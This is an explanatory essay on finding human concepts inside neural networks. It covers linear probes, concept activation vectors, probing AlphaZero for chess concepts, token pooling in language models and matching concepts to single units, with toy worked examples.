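# Finding human concepts inside neural networks by treating them as functions of the input

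## Concepts, features and readouts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large table of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand, so nobody knows beforehand what the quantities inside a trained network stand for. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In one branch of it, researchers start with an idea that people already have, such as "this statement is true" or "this chess position contains a bishop pair" (a dark-squared and a light-squared bishop belonging to the same player), and look inside the network for something that varies with it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call this concept-based interpretability in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They contrast it with reverse engineering, where researchers first take the network apart and then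 try to work out what each part does.

### Inputs, layers and activations

The input x is whatever the network processes at once, such as an image, a passage of text or a board position, encoded as numbers. These numbers pass through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, computes many weighted sums of them, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. The list that a layer computes for a given input is that layer's activations, φ(x), and a single entry in the list is a neuron. The last layer's numbers give the output, such as a class label, a chess move or a probability for each possible next word. In a language model, each layer computes a separate list for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher has to pick one token's list or combine several.

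A concept can also be written as a function c: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y is the set of values the concept can take. For a yes-or-no concept, Y is {0, 1}. For a graded concept, such as how mobile the pieces are in a chess position, Y is the real numbers. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used this definition for chess in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. The function c is defined without reference to the network. Somebody has to supply its values by annotating examples, writing a program or asking another model, so the method can find only concepts that somebody thought to define. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a broader notion, in which a concept is a "distinct, reusable unit of information" that may have no human description.

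A feature of the network is a function f(x) = g(φ(x)), where g, called a readout, is a simple map from the activations φ(x) to a value. Since φ(x) depends only on x, so does f. We can therefore compare f with the concept c on each input, even though people defined c and training produced f. To find the concept, we choose the permitted g that minimizes the average mismatch, such as the average of (g(φ(x)) − c(x))² over inputs.

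A probe is a small model g that a researcher trains on activations φ(x) to predict the concept c. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, g(φ(x)) = w·φ(x) + b, and the direction of its weight vector w in activation space is called the concept direction. For yes-or-no concepts, researchers often convert the sum into a probability using logistic regression, which *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) fits separately for each concept and layer. Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. In their survey, Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures that also affect the model's behaviour, since a function of the input can match c whether or not the network uses it.

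### Four sentences and two neurons

As a toy example, let c be the concept "this statement is true" and d the concept "this statement is about an animal". Suppose a layer has only two neurons, one computing c + d and the other computing c − d.

| Input | c | d | Sum neuron | Difference neuron | Half their total | Exactly one of c and d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whale is a mammal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
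| Iron is a metal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A whale is a fish | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Iron is a gas | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron equals c. The first is high for true statements about animals and middling for two quite different sentences, while the second is negative for a falsehood about whales. But the average of the two is exactly c, so this layer represents truth along the direction (½, ½) rather than in a single neuron. The direction for d is (½, −½), at right angles to the direction for c. Adding (1, 1) to the activations of "A whale is a fish" changes them from (1, −1) to (2, 0), which raises c from 0 to 1 and leaves d unchanged.

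The last column, "exactly one of c and d", differs from the others because no linear probe can read it off. For any weighted sum of the two neurons, with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b, the values on "A whale is a mammal" and "Iron is a gas" add up to 2w₁ + 2b, and so do the values on the other two sentences. The weighted sum therefore cannot put both sentences of one pair above a threshold and both sentences of the other pair below it. The two neurons still carry the information, since the absolute value of the difference neuron is exactly this property, so a slightly richer g can find it.

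### Scoring a match

For graded values the usual score is the coefficient of determination,

r² = 1 − Σ(c(x) − f(x))² / Σ(c(x) − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the average value of the concept and both sums run over the inputs used for testing. A perfect feature scores 1. A feature that returns c̄ every time scores 0, and one that does worse than that goes negative. Suppose the sum neuron, halved, serves as an estimate of c. Its values are 1, ½, ½ and 0, so the squared errors add up to ½. The denominator is four times ¼, or 1, and r² is 0.5. No other rescaling or shift of that neuron does better, and the difference neuron on its own also stops at 0.5.

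Accuracy suits yes-or-no concepts. It is the share of inputs on which the feature matches c after a threshold converts the feature to 0 or 1. If we label a statement true whenever the sum neuron exceeds 1.5, we classify three of the four sentences correctly and get "Iron is a metal" wrong, for an accuracy of 75%.

These scores can differ widely. In the example, the best weighted sum for "exactly one of c and d" is the constant ½, with an r² of 0, but calling the property present whenever the sum neuron exceeds 0.5 gets three sentences out of four right. That is the same 75% accuracy as the half-successful reading of truth, even though a linear fit misses this property altogether. Belinkov (2021) makes the general point in *Probing Classifiers* by asking whether an imagined score of 87.8 is high or low. Answering that requires a comparison, such as with a probe on a network with random weights,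 and those probes do better than one might expect.

A score on the examples used to fit g also means little, so researchers split their labelled inputs, fit g on a training set, and report its score on a held-out test set. The score is more reliable when the test set is larger. For accuracy, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses a standard bound, under which the accuracy measured on n independent inputs lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true accuracy with probability 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 test inputs and 1.4 for 10,000. True accuracy here means accuracy on further inputs from the same source, so the bound does not cover new kinds of input.

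### Why the readout has to be simple

If g could be any function, it could be a lookup table. The four sentences have four different activation lists, so the table could return c, d, or any other of the 16 ways of labelling four inputs with 0s and 1s. More generally, whenever a layer gives different inputs different activations, for every concept there is some g that reproduces it perfectly, if necessary by recovering the input from the activations and computing the concept from scratch. Finding such a g would therefore not be a discovery about the network.

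A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the signals in the eye, but that wouldn't show that the retina recognises objects. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina" (*Probing artificial neural networks*, 2021). Language researchers have faced it too. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built tasks that only the probe itself could learn, to measure how much of a probe's score came from its own learning.

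*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a more drastic demonstration. It studies a stricter kind of matching, in which a reversible transformation of the activations has to line up with the steps of a proposed algorithm. To test the match, researchers copy an internal value from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the transformation is unrestricted. In its experiments, even language models with random, untrained weights passed the test every time, on a task that amounts to completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Restricting the transformation to linear maps removes the problem, but the test then misses whatever a network encodes nonlinearly.

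A weighted sum with a threshold rules out little on four inputs. It can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of the toy example, all except "exactly one of c and d" and its opposite. Without a threshold, a weighted sum can equal only 6. The restriction rules out a larger share of labellings as the number of inputs grows. For twenty points in a plane, no three on a line, a thresholded weighted sum can produce only 382 of the 1,048,576 labellings, so a good fit there is hard to get by luck. But real layers have thousands of neurons, and a weighted sum with as many weights as there are training examples can generally fit any labels. Researchers therefore test the fit on held-out data, and often penalize large or numerous weights as well.

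Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues argue instead for the most complex probe, since it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations carry about the concept. This is correct about information, but it makes the question less interesting. No layer can carry more information about an input than the input itself, so by that measure the raw text or pixels would always do at least as well as any layer. A network can, however, make information more accessible, and limiting g makes that accessibility measurable. There is probably no single right place to set the limit. *Probing artificial neural networks* ties the choice to the purpose of the research, which seems right. Someone who only wants a reliable alarm can use a more elaborate g than someone who wants to claim that the network represents truth.

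### What the search is for

Much of the early work was about what a model had learned. For example, translation systems trained end to end had no explicit grammar, so researchers probed them to see how much syntax they had picked up. The same check is useful in practice when a model may be right for the wrong reason. Yan and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector with a neuron that is thought to represent lung opacity but actually responds to markings specific to one hospital.

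Probes have since found commercial use in monitoring. A probe that flags requests for help with a cyberattack needs little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues report that their best probes performed comparably to a separate language model reading the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind now runs such probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Several of the probes in the paper are small neural networks rather than weighted sums, as one would expect when the aim is detection. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), this kind of monitoring is still not widely adopted, partly because defensive and offensive security work are so hard to tell apart.

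People also hope to learn from networks that outperform them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted directions from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and turned them into puzzles for four top grandmasters. After studying the program's moves, the grandmasters found moves of that kind more often. This use fits the set-up less well, because there is no human concept c to match at the outset.

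### Four ways to search

The most direct method is to collect values of c for many inputs and train a probe to predict them. For the four sentences, this would give the weights (½, ½). Another method takes existing units, either neurons or the outputs of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features), and looks for the concept that each unit matches best. In the toy layer, no neuron would have an r² above 0.5 for truth. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) divides much of the field in this way, into explanations of layers and explanations of neurons.

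Another approach replaces labels with a relation that the concept must satisfy. Exactly one of the two whale sentences is true, and exactly one of the two iron sentences, so the values of f must add up to 1 within each pair. This excludes d but admits "this statement is false" and even a feature that always equals ½. The remaining approach is to prove what must be assumed about the data before any method can be guaranteed to recover the concept. Without labels or further assumptions, there is no such guarantee for the toy layer, because exchanging c and d only flips the sign of the difference neuron and leaves the same four points.

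## Training a probe on labelled examples

If people can label enough inputs x with a concept's value c(x), finding the concept becomes an ordinary prediction problem. The concept counts as found once a linear probe predicts c(x) accurately for inputs outside the training set. This method requires no theory of how the network works. It gives the same kind of score for every concept and layer, so results are easy to compare, although it is hard to know what a given score means.

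### From class labels to concepts

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear probes to many layers of image classifiers. They compared the probes to thermometers, since a probe measures the network without changing it. No error signal flows back from the probe into the network's weights. The labels were the classes that the network had learned to predict. In ResNet-50, a classifier for photographs, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it rose only once in between, by one percentage point. This steady decline surprised Alain and Bengio, because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes readable by a weighted sum.

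Some layers also had too many outputs to probe in full. The early layers of another classifier, Inception v3, output a few million numbers per image, so a single probe would have taken up more storage than the whole network. For that network they kept a fixed random subset of the numbers, and for ResNet-50 they averaged each channel (one filter's outputs across the whole image) into a single number. They also pointed out that a probe can test whether a layer carries information about any factor for which labels exist, not only the network's own classes.

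### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) studied concepts such as "striped", which was not one of the network's classes, using a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The method starts with two sets of inputs, one showing the concept (photos of striped things) and one chosen at random. The user collects the examples, which needn't come from the network's training data. For one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough.

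Next, a linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets at a chosen layer. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the concept examples, is the concept activation vector v. This is a concept direction in the sense used so far, fitted to a concept function that is 1 on the concept examples and 0 on the other set.

The method then measures how much a small step in that direction would change the network's output. Let h(φ(x)) be the network's score for a class, say "zebra", written as a function of the activations at the chosen layer. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for the input x, is the directional derivative

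S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(φ(x) + εv) − h(φ(x))] / ε = ∇h(φ(x)) · v.

A positive S(x) means that nudging the activations towards "striped" raises the network's output for "zebra" slightly. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

In the two-neuron layer from the previous section, the direction for truth, scaled to length 1, is (1, 1)/√2. If a later layer computes the difference between the two neurons, which equals 2d, the gradient is (1, −1) and S is zero for every sentence. This is correct because the output depends only on whether the sentence is about an animal. If the output is the sum neuron, S is about 0.71 for every sentence and the TCAV score is 1. If the output is the product of the two neurons, S is √2 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones, so the score over all four is 0.5. A score between 0 and 1 requires some nonlinearity after the chosen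 layer, because otherwise the gradient is the same for every input.

Any two sets of images, even random ones, will produce some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, and discard concepts that fail. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this removed a high score for "dotted" in pictures of zebras. The test is good at catching unstable directions, but a small effect can also pass. If the scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average of 0.54 over 500 runs would pass because it lies three standard errors from 0.5.

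Among the surviving results, "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although the network was not explicitly trained to associate the two. To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see whether it relied on the caption or the image, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people were instead shown saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affect the output. They correctly picked whether the caption or the image was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

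The example sets can also contain patterns the user didn't intend. When Kim and colleagues fitted a direction to pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, so the direction evidently included something about suits or ties. The two example sets fix the values of c only on the pictures they contain, and the classifier can use any feature that separates them.

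### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues removed that looseness by defining each concept as a program that computes c(x) for any chess position x. AlphaZero was a good test because it learned only from games against itself, so finding human concepts in it is more surprising than finding them in an image classifier trained on labels that people chose.

They took 93 of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose handwritten evaluation adds up sub-scores for features such as mobility, king safety and threats. Each sub-score has several versions, covering either side or the difference between them, and different phases of the game. They wrote another 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once or how many pawns have no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files. The positions came from 100,000 human games. After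 removing duplicates, they used about 100,000 positions to train each probe, 30,000 more for validation and 30,000 for testing. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the number of positions with each answer, which left rarer concepts with as few as 50,363 training positions.

AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, each with 256 channels laid out like an 8 × 8 chessboard, or 16,384 activations. That gives only about six training positions per weight, so an unrestricted linear probe could overfit badly. For graded concepts, McGrath and colleagues minimized

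(1/N) Σₙ (w·φ(xₙ) + b − c(xₙ))² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ| + λ|b|.

The first term is the average squared error. The rest is an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and drives many weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses a small fraction of the neurons. For yes-or-no concepts, they converted the weighted sum into a probability, as in logistic regression, before taking the squared error. They used the validation set to choose λ for each probe, from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for graded concepts and from 0.01 and 0.1 for the others.

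As a control, they also fitted the same kind of probe directly to the network's input, to see what the layers add to the board encoding. In a second control, they replaced the concept with random numbers to check that the probe couldn't simply separate arbitrary points. This is a weaker check than the control tasks above, which a probe can learn and carry over to new examples.

Because the fitting is automatic, they could repeat it for every concept at every layer and at many points during training. They scored graded concepts by r² and yes-or-no concepts by twice the accuracy minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. Plots of these scores against layer and training time show which concepts the network had learned, at which layers, and when. A second training run produced very similar plots.

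| Concept | Pattern over layers and training |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Very low early in training, climbs after 16,000 steps; r² above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps; levels off at 128,000 |
| The opponent could give mate if handed the move | Rises through the whole depth of the trained network |
| Threats; imbalance between piece types | Peaks in an early layer of the trained network, then drops sharply |
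| Material count for one side | High everywhere, including at the input |
| Pawns on squares of the same colour as the side's only bishop | Low even at its peak |

The r² of 0.75 is impressive given that the probe is predicting an engine's overall score for a position. The mate threat result is perhaps more telling, since it concerns what the opponent could do next. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network itself computes at least one move ahead, without the search that AlphaZero runs on top of it. Many concepts started to become readable about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run, shortly before the program settled on recognisable openings.

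Probing only the last layer can miss concepts that fade in later layers. Either the network discards the information after using it, or later layers store it in a form that no weighted sum can read, and the probes can't distinguish these cases. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, found a similar pattern in small image classifiers. Probes for "snake" improved steadily with depth, while probes for a boundary between fine texture and smooth background did best in the middle layers. Snakes were among the classes the network had to name, whereas the texture boundary was useful only as an intermediate step. The texture result is uncertain, though, because it rests on a validation set of 20 images, for which the error bound quoted earlier gives a margin of 30 percentage points. Averaging over five networks doesn't help much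 because all five see the same images.

A few chess concepts scored near zero everywhere, and the low-scoring ones were disproportionately about pawns. The penalty may be the cause, since there are more pawns than any other type of piece and a probe needs many weights to track them.

### What the errors revealed

McGrath and colleagues also looked at where a good probe failed. They took the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network and picked out the test positions with the largest 0.05% of squared errors, about 15 positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated the position better for White than Stockfish did, and White could capture Black's queen in all 12.

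A good explanation for this is that the two programs search differently. Stockfish extends its search when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for it. The probe therefore mispredicted Stockfish's score in a way that makes sense for AlphaZero. This was also the first combination of concept, layer and training step the researchers tried, so the pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

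I take this to be the best argument in the study for reading the probe as a measurement of something in the network.

 

We would not expect a probe that fitted Stockfish's score by luck to make the same meaningful mistake 12 times. The repeated mistake also shows that a feature can differ systematically from the concept even when r² is high. AlphaZero's own evaluation seems to be the closest thing it has to Stockfish's evaluation.

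McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the values of human concepts, without using its activations. Material began to contribute to the prediction at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000, around when probes could first predict many of these concepts from the network's activations. The similar timing suggests a link, but both analyses are correlational.

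### What the penalty hides

The L1 penalty can make a probe understate how well a layer represents a concept. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary channel that is positive on the square of a capturable queen and zero elsewhere. The channel fully determines whether the queen can be captured, but a probe needs a weight on each of the 64 squares to read it. Suppose, in a simplified linear version, that the channel's positive value is 1, and that a capturable queen stands on a particular square in a share p of the positions. A weight w on that square contributes p(1 − w)² to the average squared error and λw to the penalty. The total is smallest at w = 1 − λ/(2p), or at zero once p falls below λ/2. With λ = 0.01, the probe ignores every square that holds a capturable queen in fewer than one position in 200. If those squares account for a fifth of the positions with a capturable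 queen, the probe gets 90% of a balanced test set right and scores 0.8, even though the layer represents the concept perfectly.

In chess, the difference in material between the two sides is a weighted sum of the input, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, so an unpenalized probe could compute it exactly from the board encoding. Yet penalized probes could predict it only after the network was trained, and did so better from deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the penalty confines the probe to a limited part of the input, and that the later layers store the difference compactly. A score that rises with depth can therefore mean that the network has gathered a concept into fewer neurons without computing anything new, which makes comparison with the input a weaker control.

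Konz and colleagues restricted their probes more directly, by setting all but the k largest weights to zero. Accuracy generally rose with k, and the sparse probes did much worse than the full ones. The alternative is a ridge penalty on the squared weights. If two neurons both equal c, an L1 penalty is the same whether the probe puts a weight of 1 on one of them or ½ on each, while a ridge penalty is half as large for the even split. Ridge therefore suits a concept that many neurons share, but the resulting probe is less helpful for choosing which neurons to examine.

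McGrath and colleagues say that no value of r² marks a concept as present. One reason is that r² depends on how much the concept varies across the test positions, so the same probe can score differently on different positions. An average squared error of 1 gives an r² of 0.75 if the concept's variance is 4, and 0.9 if it is 10. Scores can also fall short because the network builds a concept gradually. Each of AlphaZero's convolutions combines only neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop's long diagonal takes several layers to cross the board, and early layers reveal only the captures made from nearby. Other concepts, such as the worth of a threat, involve judgement, and a network and an engine may judge them differently. McGrath and colleagues trust sharp jumps in r² between layers or training steps more than any single score.

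A probe with a high score may still have found a confounder, a property that is correlated with the concept in the data. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) give a small demonstration in *Concept backpropagation*, using the same loss. Their network predicted house prices in California, and their concept was the number of bedrooms per occupant. They then searched for small changes to an input that would raise the probe's output. In three of the five examples shown, the changes also increased the total number of rooms, which isn't part of the concept. Houses with more bedrooms tend to have more rooms, and the probe had evidently used both. More test data of the same kind wouldn't have exposed this, because the two would be correlated there too.

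### Choosing tokens in a language model

A chess position always has 64 squares, but a text can have any number of tokens, so researchers have to choose or combine the tokens' activations, a step called pooling. They often use the last token's activations, which can draw on everything before it. But *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that information from earlier tokens is compressed and filtered by the time it reaches the last one, so pooling over the whole text can recover a signal that no single position keeps.

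The simplest alternative is the mean. In the form that Kramár and colleagues give for a text of n tokens, the probe's output is

f(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ w·φⱼ(x),

where φⱼ(x) is the list for token j. Because the probe is linear, averaging the scores of all tokens is the same as scoring the average token. This works well for properties that run through a whole text, such as its tone, and badly for those that depend on a word or two. Suppose one token in 400 has a score of 1 and the others have random scores around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean then shifts by 0.0025, which is lost in random variation of about 0.01. The maximum is typically about 0.6 without the special token and about 1 with it, so it separates the two cases fairly well.

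Taking the maximum can mean two different things. One is to fit a direction at the last token, apply it to every token, and keep the highest score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that this did worse than reading the last token alone in every case. This is probably because activations at the last token are distributed differently from those at other tokens, so the direction doesn't transfer to them. The other is to take each neuron's maximum over the text first and fit the probe to those values, which avoids the mismatch.

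### Which concepts a linear probe recovers

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each: Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral. Each concept had about 700 positive and 700 negative training examples, and most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive passage above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

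| AUROC | Concepts | Source of the negative passages |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Academic tone, bureaucratic style, code documentation, narrative | A different kind of text |
| Above 0.90 | Depression, planning | Related sources, without the concept's keywords |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | Toxicity, deference, film-review sentiment | The same sources, with the opposite label |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | Numerical precision | A different kind of text |
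| 0.70 to 0.90 | Frustration, conditionality | The same passages, reworded to remove the concept |
| About 0.4 | Causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality, density of negation | The same passages, reworded to remove the concept |

The choice of examples, shown in the last column of the table, may partly explain why linear probes appear to recover the general style of a text but miss its logical connectives. The positive examples of academic tone are abstracts of scientific papers and the negative ones are Reddit posts, so they also differ in subject, vocabulary and layout. A probe could score above 0.90 by recognising any of these differences. All five failures come from the stricter design, in which the two passages of a pair differ only in the words that carry the concept.

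Agarwal describes the five as near chance and concludes that the models don't represent them well at the chosen layers. But the score of 0.39 for causation is too far below 0.5 to be near chance, since the margin of error is less than 0.03 even for a single fold of the data. The probes ranked passages the wrong way round more often than guessing would. One plausible cause is that the two passages of a pair landed in different folds, so the probe trained on one passage and was tested on a nearly identical one with the opposite label. If so, the low scores partly reflect how the data were split, and we still don't know how well these models encode causation or hedging.

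Scores varied less between pooling rules than between concepts. The best rule, which splits the passage into four equal parts, averages each part, and then averages the four results, scored 0.780 on average across concepts and models. The plain mean scored 0.770 and the last token 0.764. For a passage of 300 tokens or more, the best rule is almost the same as the plain mean, with no token's weight differing by more than about 3%, so its higher score is hard to explain except on the two concepts with much shorter texts. Two identically defined rules, which both read the first token, also have different scores, 0.50 and 0.66, so small differences between the rules may not be meaningful. The method of fitting the direction mattered more than the pooling rule. Subtracting the average negative activations from the average positive ones scored 0.737 over all pooling rules, slightly ahead of logistic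 regression at 0.731, while using the main axis of variation in the differences scored 0.706.

Probes do well on at least some concepts that experts have labelled sentence by sentence. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used probes to detect whether sentences from company reports and news articles were about environmental, social or governance matters, with 2,000 labelled sentences for each topic. They fitted a ridge probe to each layer of four language models and combined the layers' scores by logistic regression. The best pooling rule was the last token for environmental sentences and the maximum for social and governance sentences.

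| Accuracy | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | 86.4% |
| Best classifier trained specially for the topic | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |

The probes performed nearly as well as language models that other researchers had trained specially for each topic, and in eleven of twelve comparisons they were at least as accurate as asking the same model a yes-or-no question. Word counts serve as the baseline here, as the board encoding did for AlphaZero. Compared with word counts, the activations added six or seven percentage points for environmental and social sentences but less than one for governance, so the probe's 86% on governance is little evidence of what the model computes beyond the words themselves.

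### What a nonlinear probe adds

Agarwal also fitted a small two-layer neural network to the averaged activations to test whether the linear probe missed any information. In Llama and Gemma, the network beat the linear probe by at least 0.03 for frustration, film-review sentiment, toxicity and deference. In Mistral, the gain for sentiment was 0.027. For these concepts, the activations hold some information that a weighted sum does not capture.

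Despite its extra flexibility, the nonlinear probe scored between 0.008 and 0.18 lower than the linear one on causation, contrast and hedging. Agarwal attributes this to overfitting. The results for legal formality and density of negation are unclear because the paper lists both concepts among those that gained from the nonlinear probe and also among those that lost. If matched pairs were divided between the training and test sets, a more flexible probe would memorize the training passages more thoroughly and do even worse on their counterparts in the test set, so this comparison can't show whether the concepts are absent.

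## Matching concepts to individual units

A probe can combine thousands of neurons, so its score depends partly on how well its weights were fitted. Some researchers avoid this by counting a concept as found only when it matches a single unit in the network. They compute the unit's value on many labelled inputs and compare those values with c(x), without fitting any weights.

Picking the best-matching neuron is still a selection, but from a limited set of options. With a fixed threshold for each neuron, a layer of 16,384 neurons (the size of AlphaZero's) gives at most 16,384 ways to label a set of inputs. If those neurons fired at random, about 97 of them would still label at least 16 of 20 inputs correctly. With 100 inputs, the chance that even one neuron would label at least 80 correctly is about 1 in 100,000.

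In most of this work, the researcher starts with a unit and looks for the concept that fits it best, which is the reverse of probing.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed the method for image networks. The units they studied are channels, which have a value at every position in the image, so they needed concepts with a location too. They merged several annotated image collections into one, called Broden, whose labels range from colours and textures to body parts, objects and whole scenes. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

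The procedure for a unit k has five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image, and mark the pixels where it exceeds the threshold. Call this set M(x).
4. For each concept, let L(x) be the set of pixels with that label, and compute the intersection over union, IoU = Σ|M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ|M(x) ∪ L(x)|. Both sums run over the images that have labels of the concept's category.
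5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

The cutoff is stricter than it looks because the fixed threshold limits how high the IoU can go. The unit marks only about 0.5% of all pixels, so its IoU with a concept that covers a larger share q can't exceed about 0.005/q. For a colour that covers an eighth of all pixels, the limit is 0.04, even if the unit responds to nothing else. If a concept covers 0.5% of pixels, a random mask of the same size would score about 0.0025. An IoU of 0.04 is therefore well above chance but can be far from a match. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

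Human raters also checked the labels by looking at the most strongly activating regions of 15 images per unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few names for simple visual patterns. If the right concept is missing, the method can only assign the nearest available one, such as "crosswalk" for a unit that a person had labelled "horizontal lines".

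### Why a single neuron might matter

Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the information they contain, and the next layer can undo the rotation so that the network's output stays the same. Earlier work had found random combinations of neurons to be as interpretable as single neurons, which would make a match between a neuron and a concept uninteresting.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and repeated the procedure. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations produced smaller drops. This is good evidence that training had aligned concepts with individual channels.

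If the neurons in the two-neuron layer from the first section computed c and d directly, each would match a concept perfectly. Rotating that layer by 45 degrees and rescaling it gives the sum and difference neurons, whose r² for either concept is at most 0.5. An unpenalized linear probe scores the same on both layers, because its weights can undo the rotation and rescaling. Matching concepts to units therefore measures whether a concept has a neuron to itself, which the probe's score does not.

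The alignment also depends on how the network was trained. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, reduced the number of detectors considerably while slightly improving accuracy. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white images had almost no colour detectors.

### Logical combinations of concepts

A unit may respond to something that no single label describes. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore searched for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their beam search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each by one more concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats.

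Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 of a scene classifier "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised this to 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields other than football fields. Over all 512 units in the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Some of this rise is automatic, because a longer formula can always repeat a shorter one. An IoU of 0.099 is also still low. If the unit's mask and the formula's region were the same size, only 18% of each would overlap with the other.

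Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. You can't tell from the formula alone which kind a unit is. One unit responded to vertical rails, but Broden has no label for those, so the unit's formula was "cradle OR bus OR fire escape", which looks like a random list.

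A unit that matches a formula well isn't necessarily useful to the network. In the scene classifier, accuracy tended to be higher on inputs that activated well-matched units (a correlation of 0.31). In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy tended to be lower on such inputs (a correlation of −0.60). Its well-matched units had often learned crude rules, such as predicting a contradiction when "man" appears in only the first sentence.

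Beam search may also miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces it with an exact search. A harder problem is that the formula describes only the highest activations. In the toy layer, the sum neuron exceeds 1.5 only for "A whale is a mammal", so "true AND about an animal" has an IoU of 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 changes the perfect formula to "true OR about an animal". Neither formula shows that the neuron adds the two concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) addresses this by dividing a unit's activations into several ranges and finding a formula for each.

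### Ranking inputs instead of overlapping regions

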